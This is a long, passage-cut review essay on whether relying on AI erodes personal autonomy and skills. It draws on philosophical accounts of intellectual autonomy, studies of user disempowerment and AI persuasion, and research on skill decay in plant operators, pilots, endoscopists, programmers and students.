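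Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, follows the philosophers Roberts and Wood in holding that an intellectually autonomous person relies on other people and on technology to an appropriate extent while continuing to direct her own thinking. Someone who never trusted others and resisted all their influence would be independent but would know very little. An autonomous person should outsource mental tasks to gain knowledge, but stop where she would lose the capacity for self-direction.

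Carter describes several ways of passing that point. One is learned helplessness, in which people who repeatedly lack control stop trying to gain it. He cites simulator tests in which drivers accustomed to satellite navigation were more likely than map readers to pass the same place twice without noticing. Another involves menus, such as a page of search results, which narrow a person's options before she chooses. A coding agent can do the same by naming only two causes of a failure. Carter thinks the danger comes not from technology as such but from tools that shape a person's beliefs without being properly integrated into her own thinking.

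Carter's 2022 book, *Autonomous Knowledge*, states a more exact condition. On his account, a belief lacks autonomy, and so isn't knowledge, if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her cognitive competences and, as a result, she can't easily give it up. Tweedt's review, also titled *Autonomous Knowledge*, gives the example of two women who both believe, correctly, that Tiro was Cicero's scribe. Ann read it in a book, but scientists brainwashed Beth into believing it, so Beth doesn't know it. In *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, Sylvan says the bold part of the theory is its claim that this requirement is independent of the usual ones, such as justification.

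Tweedt objects to the clause about giving up a belief. Suppose a device secretly implants beliefs in a man but also makes him drop them when he meets good contrary evidence. Under the clause, his beliefs would be autonomous, but Carter elsewhere denies that such a man believes autonomously. Tweedt would keep only the part about how the belief arose.

A chatbot user can easily meet the condition, with or without the clause. The programmer reads an answer, finds it plausible and believes it, and nothing has bypassed her competences. Carter's 2017 standard is harder to meet because it also covers the effects of habit. She could acquire all her beliefs by reading and judging, and still be unable to choose her own questions after some years.

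In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) thinks the word "autonomy" is misleading. He thinks the virtue lies in thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say. He disagrees with Carter less than his title suggests, because responding intelligently to testimony also requires being able to tell good testimony from bad.

### Attention, self-knowledge and moral judgement

People need only a modest capacity for sustained attention and effort to own their choices. People with poor concentration manage with lists, alarms and helpful friends, and their choices remain their own. An assistant could help the programmer in the same way by splitting her retraining into small steps. She would still have to keep a question in mind long enough to weigh an answer, and stick to a decision long enough to act on it. Some experiments have found that people give up sooner after using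 AI, but a small drop in persistence would leave most adults well above this minimum.

People need to know their own limits when they delegate, because they must decide which of their judgements are weak enough to hand over. The programmer may be right to distrust her forecasts of the job market but wrong to distrust her sense that she dislikes hospitals. A single choice can be someone's own without this knowledge, since an overconfident man who ignores all advice still makes mistakes that are entirely his own.

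The test is hardest to apply to moral perception and judgement. A manager who humiliates his staff and sees nothing wrong with it still owns what he does, so ownership doesn't require good moral judgement. But the programmer wants to be fair to her colleagues, and if she couldn't recognise unfairness, she wouldn't know when she or others were being unfair. An AI could tell her that a joke in a meeting had been cruel, but unless she could see why, she would be obeying a verdict rather than acting on a reason she understood. So this capacity passes the test for anyone who wants to treat others well, which is nearly everyone.

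Moral judgment may also depend on practice. Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) argues that practical wisdom and good character can't develop without moral skills, and that information technology may erode those skills. Its examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. Brian Patrick Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* applies the idea to AI, arguing that people who delegate moral decisions get less practice at making them and become worse at it unless they take care not to. For instance, if the programmer has the assistant write every difficult message to her brother, she no longer has to work out what she should apologize for.

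This argument is a hypothesis about skill, and Vallor leaves the outcome open. She thinks the same technologies could also improve moral skills, although market and cultural forces don't currently favour that. Charles Ess, in an expert forecast for 2035, is more pessimistic and expects AI systems to remove many of the opportunities people need to acquire and practise virtues. Neither measures a decline. Moral situations arise in families, queues and meetings as well as on screens, so AI would have to take over much of ordinary life before someone ran out of chances to practise.

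### Whether delegation is itself an exercise of agency

A patient with a heart condition asks a cardiologist which drug to take, then takes it without learning how it works. She is still running her own life, because she wanted to stay well, chose someone competent and acted on the answer. By the same reasoning, if the assistant can predict better than the programmer which career she will find worthwhile, letting it choose is a sensible use of her agency, and insisting on choosing for herself looks like vanity. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, identifies the same tension in inquiry. Taking a question seriously seems to mean using the best available route to the answer, which typically isn't thinking for oneself.

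Raz's theory of authority, in the same book as his conditions of autonomy, supports the patient. He argues that an authority is normally legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding for themselves would. But he recognises that it can also be desirable for people to run their lives by their own judgment, which plausibly applies to choosing a career but not to choosing a heart drug.

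The most promising reply to the delegation argument is that delegation stays one's own only while one can review it and withdraw it. This should require a real chance to review the arrangement from time to time, but not the power to withdraw at every moment or undo every result. A patient under general anaesthetic can't withdraw anything for two hours, and Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't change course when he heard the Sirens. Both were still carrying out their own decisions, because they had set the limits in advance and could review them afterwards. A patient can't get her appendix back, but she can decide whether to let the same surgeon operate on her again.

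A person who delegates her thinking to an AI must be able to withdraw, which takes more than the freedom to stop using it. She has to be able to reconsider her goals, weigh reasons and recognise what she doesn't know. Delegation can replace many skills, but it depends on these capacities. A programmer can close her AI assistant whenever she likes, but if she has no idea what she would want without it, she will open it again the next morning.

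The programmer could also delegate the review by asking the AI whether to keep relying on it. Even if the AI is reliable and answers truthfully, she needs some reason of her own to accept its answer. If she has none and would have accepted any answer, the arrangement continues whatever she thinks of it.

The programmer also delegates a different kind of decision than the patient does. The cardiologist chooses how to reach a goal the patient already has, while choosing a career is partly choosing what to care about. The distinction isn't sharp. If a drug adds a year of life but causes constant nausea, a good doctor asks the patient whether the extra year is worth it to her.

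Suppose the programmer tells the assistant what she wants from work, asks for occupations she hasn't considered, spends a day in a clinic and then takes the recommendation. The choice is hers even though the idea came from the AI. Now suppose she is torn between two careers that would both suit her, lets the assistant pick, and plans to think again after a year of training. This is also her choice, because she would be well served by either career and has kept the question open. The choice stops being hers if she accepts the recommendation without any view of what she wants from a career and, whenever she has doubts, asks the assistant whether to take them seriously and does what it recommends. She may be content, but the training will change what she cares about, so predicting her contentment partly means predicting how someone shaped by the assistant's choice will feel.

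### Disempowerment in real conversations

On the day she resigns, an observer might not be able to tell these cases apart. Researchers who study AI use from transcripts face the same difficulty. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic (untrue to her own values) or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured three kinds of potential for disempowerment:

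- reality distortion, where the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs
- value judgement distortion, where the user delegates moral judgements to the AI
- action distortion, where the user delegates decisions or actions that involve her values

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. For action, a moderate rating meant, for example, that the user regularly asked what to do about significant matters, and a severe rating meant that the user outsourced many decisions across different parts of life. In a validation set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard with only four levels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

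Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those on software development. Users delegated action most often in their personal relationships, followed by work and careers. They often asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and appeared to send them unchanged.

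The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back to express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot.

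In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Reviewing what they delegate may therefore help people notice a message they regret but not a false belief, since a man who now believes that his colleagues are spying on him sees nothing to review. However, approval isn't evidence of harm. As Sharma and colleagues note, the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and someone who defers knowingly may be exercising her agency.

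The study therefore shows that some people hand value-laden choices to an AI, mostly in their private lives, but not that they have lost the ability to make those choices. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities, and someone who lets an AI misstate her views may still have been able to state them herself. They also agree that losing a skill needn't disempower anyone. Because they saw each conversation in isolation, they couldn't tell a user who would think again after a year from one who never would. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

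### Persuasion and independence

The people in those conversations mostly sought the AI's opinion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied what happens when an AI tries to change someone's mind, which bears on Raz's condition of independence. In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with either a human or an AI persuader and weren't told which. Most conversations were about one of ten UK policy questions, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

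The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the debaters' deficit to 4.1 points. In another experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and an AI raised about 15 pence more per person for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

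The AI's advantage apparently came from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, this number closely tracked how much people changed their views.

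Changing someone's mind doesn't in itself threaten her agency. If hearing more claims persuades her because one of them is a new consideration that she finds convincing, she has learned a reason and acted on it. But if she takes the number of claims as a sign that the case must be strong, she is responding to something other than the reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell which happened. Either way, it is worrying that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. In these conversations, at least, people were poor at judging what to believe, though they were judging a stranger without knowing whether it was a machine.

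Most of the AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. By then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the original conversation. The follow-up doesn't show whether people had thought the arguments over and rejected them or had forgotten them, and only the former would have used the capacities that agency needs.

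These results come from single conversations, with a median length of 14 minutes, in which systems were instructed to argue for one side. The programmer's assistant has no such instructions, but she has consulted it every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open for future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

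## How practised skills fade when AI does the work

Years of daily use may change what the programmer can do as well as what she believes. Suppose she handled 100 software faults a year before she had the agent, 90 of them routine, such as a full disk, and 10 hard. The agent takes over the routine ones first, because they resemble faults that people have solved thousands of times. That leaves her with the 10 hard ones. A better agent then takes eight of those and leaves her the two it couldn't solve. The routine faults were dull, but they kept her familiar with the layout of the logs and the quirks of the payment service, and she used that knowledge to solve the hard ones.

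She may still cope, because a hard fault probably exercises more of her skill than a routine one and she has more time to spend on it. Whether that is enough depends on how fast her skill fades as practice becomes rare.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) gave the first full statement of this process in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who run industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

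An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level in a few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only watched the plant for a long time may have become a beginner again. He may then be unable to tell whether the plant is responding oddly because something is broken or because he misjudged his last adjustment. When he takes over, something has probably gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

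Thinking skills decline for a different reason. An operator has to know the plant well to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge argues that people struggle to retrieve knowledge they seldom use, and that they gain knowledge of the plant only by acting and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute.

Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice. People don't always give up their skills willingly, and she knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process back to manual. Her paper doesn't estimate how fast a skill fades.

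### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled results from 53 articles. In the typical study, people trained on a task, took a test, went without practice for a while and took the test again. The researchers expressed the change as an effect size:

d = (M₂ − M₁)/S

Here M₁ is the average score right after training, M₂ is the average after the gap, and S is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A d of −1 means the average fell by one standard deviation.

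| Time without practice | Number of results | Change in performance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.27 puts the average score after the gap below about 90% of the scores straight after training. That is a large loss, but it doesn't mean people lost 90% of the skill. If everyone scored between 80 and 90 after training, a fall of one or two standard deviations might be only a few points. The paper's abstract gives a slightly larger loss of −1.4 for gaps of more than a year.

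Each row of the table also pools different studies of different tasks, so the rows don't form a forgetting curve. The loss after one to three months is smaller than the loss within the first week, which would be very odd for a single skill. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less. Longer gaps did tend to go with greater losses, but the relationship was weak.

Performance also declined more on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, than on physical tasks, which involve things like strength and coordination (average d of −1.15 against −0.75). Accuracy declined much more than speed (−1.00 against −0.32). This may explain part of the gap between cognitive and physical tasks, because 28% of the physical results measured speed, compared with 13% of the cognitive ones. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*,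 also links greater cognitive demands to greater decay. The two meta-analyses have different results for tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as preflight checks. Arthur and colleagues found that skill at these tasks lasted better than skill at open-ended ones, but they suspected that an uneven mix of studies had produced the result.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer and much larger review of 457 reports, estimated how quickly skills fade without practice. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month, and people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after roughly six and a half months. They lost half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. These rates apply to procedures with a physical component, so they may not hold for debugging.

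The programmer can't use these figures to predict when she will lose her skill. Most of the people Arthur and colleagues included had learned a task in a laboratory and then stopped doing it altogether. She has ten years' experience and still reads code every day, and both should slow her decline. Training well beyond the first success is supposed to protect a skill, but only 30 of the results included any information about such training, too few for a good test.

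Arthur and colleagues also left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, because they counted rehearsal as practice. They noted that cognitive tasks are especially suited to mental rehearsal. A programmer who works out her own repair before reading the agent's might therefore keep more of her skill than one who only reads the agent's.

### Airline pilots without their computers

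Pilots of highly automated aircraft resemble the programmer more closely than laboratory volunteers do, because they are experts who keep working alongside the machine. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) took its hypotheses from a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who had trained pilots to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

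To find out whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. A copilot carried out whatever tasks they delegated but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. In the hardest condition, they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two of the 16 practised this even sometimes. On the way to the airport in this condition, they strayed from an assigned course once in 48 opportunities, from an assigned speed seven times and from an assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from the course, but strayed from the speed four times and the altitude once. These differences were not statistically significant, though a study of 16 pilots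 could easily miss a modest decline. The pilots had more trouble in the missed approach, when the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows it, and had the pilots navigate by older radio beacons. All 16 had trained thoroughly with beacons but no longer practised with them. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it successfully. But seven then misjudged the missed approach point, six flew the wrong heading after it, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without an error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment. They made their serious mistakes because they failed to consult the chart, work out where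 they were and decide what to do next.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and made some instruments give false readings. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But when an altimeter began to lag, five of the 16 pilots never compared it with the working altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

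Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the evidence of decline depends on what they reported about their training. The inference is fairly safe for navigation, because all 16 said they had trained thoroughly, but weaker for diagnosing faults, because three didn't report much training in dealing with puzzling instruments and may never have been good at it. The 1971 experiment tested its pilots twice, but they had stopped flying altogether in between. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that thinking skills fade faster than hand skills and that working alongside automation doesn't fully prevent the loss.

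Pilots may keep more of their skill if they pay attention while the computer navigates. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates get mental practice that inattentive pilots miss. But the experimenter asked these questions during the same sessions as the tests, so the pilots whose minds wandered may have made more errors because they were less attentive that day, not because they had lost more skill.

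In 1983 Bainbridge expected manual control to decay as well, so the pilots' results are more encouraging about hand skills than she was. The results offer programmers little reassurance, because the hand skill in programming is typing, and losing that is not a concern. The agent takes over the software equivalents of navigation and fault-finding, such as tracking how far a change has got, knowing what must come next and working out why a reading looks wrong.

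Accounting also involves almost no hand skill. Scientific American's June 2026 report *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. Researchers found that after losing the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates go with better cancer prevention. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how this rate changed at four Polish centres that had begun using an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen.

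The centres introduced the system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on it was active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction, between 8 September 2021 and 9 March 2022. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

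| Period and method | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. It fell at all four centres. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). There is therefore no sign that doctors missed more of these, but they are rare enough that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

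A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each examination, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they took.

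The adjustments only partly deal with this. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The analysis divided patients by age only into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings.

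The colonoscopies done with AI add to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had got worse only when working without AI, the rate with AI should have been well above the original 28.4%. It was 25.3%, though after adjustment the difference from the earlier period wasn't statistically significant. The rates both with and without AI would have been lower if later patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors had begun to look less carefully whether or not they were using AI.

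Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. Data from similar centres that didn't adopt AI in those months would help to separate the explanations. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

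Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to find adenomas. They still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and skills usually take months to fade even when people stop using them. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI helped them find growths. Lower motivation and focus would be a change in disposition more than a loss of skill. A missed adenoma is just as dangerous to the patient in either case, but a change in disposition might reverse if the doctors knew that someone was checking their results.

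Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues of colonoscopy with computer-aided detection and calls it "a reassuring signal". Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. The same article reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but this doesn't show that they are losing skills.

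### Skills and general capacities

Pilots who navigate badly without a computer have not necessarily become worse at reasoning. In the Science News report *Is AI making us dumber?*, Rosen (2026) answers "Maybe not" but warns that skills are at risk. Some psychologists hold that specific skills suffer while attention, reasoning and working memory resist change.

The evidence from pilots fits this view. On the same day, they steered well and tuned their radio beacons correctly but lost track of what to do next. A general decline in attention should have affected all three to some extent. Arthur and colleagues likewise conclude that how much skill people lose depends on the task and situation. If that is right, a fall in someone's score at debugging or reading scans does not by itself show general cognitive decline.

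General capacities could still weaken in people who use a language model for most of their thinking, at home as well as at work. To test this, researchers would have to give the same people unfamiliar problems over several years and compare heavy AI users with light ones. They would also have to allow for the possibility that people who already dislike mental effort use AI more.

AI researchers have shown little interest even in the narrower question of skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. This partly reflects where they looked, since the studies of pilots and endoscopists appeared in human-factors and medical journals.

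Someone who has to take over from a machine needs more than intact general capacities. The pilots who repeatedly set off the stall warning could presumably still reason well about most things, but making sense of puzzling instrument readings while flying is a separate skill. Seven of the 16 pilots said they practised this skill at least sometimes in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the rest, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

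## How learners using AI fail to acquire skills

The pilots and endoscopists learned their work long before a machine took over part of it, but the programmer's junior colleague has used the agent since his first day. Whether he is missing anything depends on how people acquire skills.

### Why effort teaches

Suppose a customer complains that the shop refunded her twice, and the junior colleague has to find out why. Working alone, he would first try to recall how refunds work. He might guess that the refund code ran twice, but find from the log that it ran only once. He would then have to think of other causes, and after an hour he might discover that the shop's server repeats any request the bank is slow to answer. If he pastes the complaint into the agent instead, he gets the cause and a fix within a minute.

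He would have learned in several ways during that hour. Recalling something, which psychologists call retrieval, usually strengthens the memory more than rereading it does. His wrong guess would have exposed a mistake in his understanding of the system, which he would have corrected by reading the log. He would also have practised searching for a cause, which he will need to do for faults unrelated to refunds.

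The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call obstacles of this kind *desirable difficulties*. They make practice slower and more prone to error but improve what the learner remembers and can do later. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different types of problem, and testing oneself instead of rereading. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, so a beginner who can't read the log gains little from staring at it for an hour. The idea depends on distinguishing performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what lasts. Help that makes practice easier can improve performance while reducing learning.

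People can still learn from a ready answer, even though it removes the recall, the wrong guess and the search. Beginners often learn well from worked solutions if they try to explain each step to themselves. The junior colleague could ask the agent why the server repeats requests, then predict what would happen if it didn't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes a substitute mode, in which AI replaces the learner's practice, from a complement mode, in which AI explains, hints and checks while the learner keeps practising. Both modes can produce the same repair, so a manager who sees only the repair can't tell which mode the colleague used.

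### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how much people learn from a task when AI can do it for them. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python code library for handling several tasks at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to build two features with it. About half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mainly on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills the researchers considered most important for overseeing AI-written code.

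According to Anthropic, whose research programme produced the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67% (Anthropic's chart shows about 65%). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

During the task, the median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI, according to the blog Engineer's Codex. Shen and Tamkin suspect that participants without AI became better at debugging because they resolved these errors themselves. The Bjorks' theory would predict this, but Shen and Tamkin didn't vary the number of errors, so they couldn't test it directly.

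They also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
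| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to check the code and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who used the AI to understand the code averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix the code averaged about 33%. Those who kept asking the AI to fix errors took the longest and learned the least, so spending time and having trouble were not enough for people to learn. Those who asked only about concepts also ran into many errors but resolved them on their own.

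These groups are far too small to show which pattern is best. The highest average comes from two people, and one unusually able engineer could account for much of it. The participants also chose how to use the AI. Those who already understood this kind of programming may have asked more useful questions, so the questions may partly reflect their ability.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke agrees that people who hand a whole problem to a model learn less from it. He objects to the finding that AI saved little time, because about half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. Excluding them, the AI users were 25% faster. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, already an old model.

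Goedecke also points out that someone who learns less from each task may complete more tasks. A programmer who learns three-quarters as much per task learns the same amount overall if he completes a third more tasks. At the average speeds in the study he would complete only about 9% more, but with a modern agent he might complete several times as many. However, this assumes that what he learns from each task simply adds up. Glancing at four repairs may teach the junior colleague how four parts of the system fit together without teaching him to repair any of them. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand.

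### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments that measured both what people had learned and how long they kept trying. The 1,222 participants were recruited online. In the first two experiments, they solved fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers to the fraction problems. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems, which were the same for both groups. Participants could skip any problem.

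| Experiment | People analysed (AI, no AI) | Solved at the end (AI, no AI) | Skipped at the end (AI, no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| 3. Reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer of the final problems in all three experiments. It also skipped significantly more problems in the first and third, but the overall difference in skipping was not significant in the second (p = 0.24). Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in problems solved in each experiment. That half may reflect a change in disposition more than in skill, because some people who skipped might have been able to find the answer.

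The first experiment has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who couldn't do basic fractions. People in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers, whereas people in the other group had to do the fractions themselves. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%), but only six of the 191 with it (3%). The group without AI had therefore lost many of its weakest members before the comparison. If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the final problems, including them would bring both groups to about 55%, closing the gap. This assumption is extreme, but the possibility makes the first experiment weak evidence on its own.

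Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used it to decide whom to exclude. They removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The exclusions had probably inflated the first result, so the second gives the better estimate for fractions.

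After the second experiment, the researchers asked the people with AI how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Asking for hints may not explain the higher score, because the researchers randomly assigned who had AI, but the people with AI chose what to ask. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would probably both ask for answers and give up later.

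The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but its three easy problems were a poor measure of ability or motivation. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the AI at all, and they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group without access. The AI can't have taught them anything if they didn't use it, so they were probably better at fractions or keener to do them. The people who wanted hints could have differed from those who wanted answers in a similar way.

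The conditions also differed from those of a job or a course, because participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers and they could skip questions without penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change how long people expect a task to take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They also think people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. Participants may also have been annoyed to lose a useful tool, which might have passed by the next day.

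### A tutor that gives hints

To find out whether hints protect learning, researchers have to decide who gets them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned about 50 classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in total, to study with books and notes only, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version of GPT-4 that acted as a tutor. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or AI. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so the pupils had a reason to try, unlike the people in the fraction experiments.

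The researchers gave the tutor the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the full solution. One problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. They told the tutor to start by asking what the pupil knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the pupil gave the slope of the original line as 2 instead of 2/3, the tutor was to explain that the equation wasn't yet in a form that showed the slope, leaving the pupil to write the equation of the parallel line.

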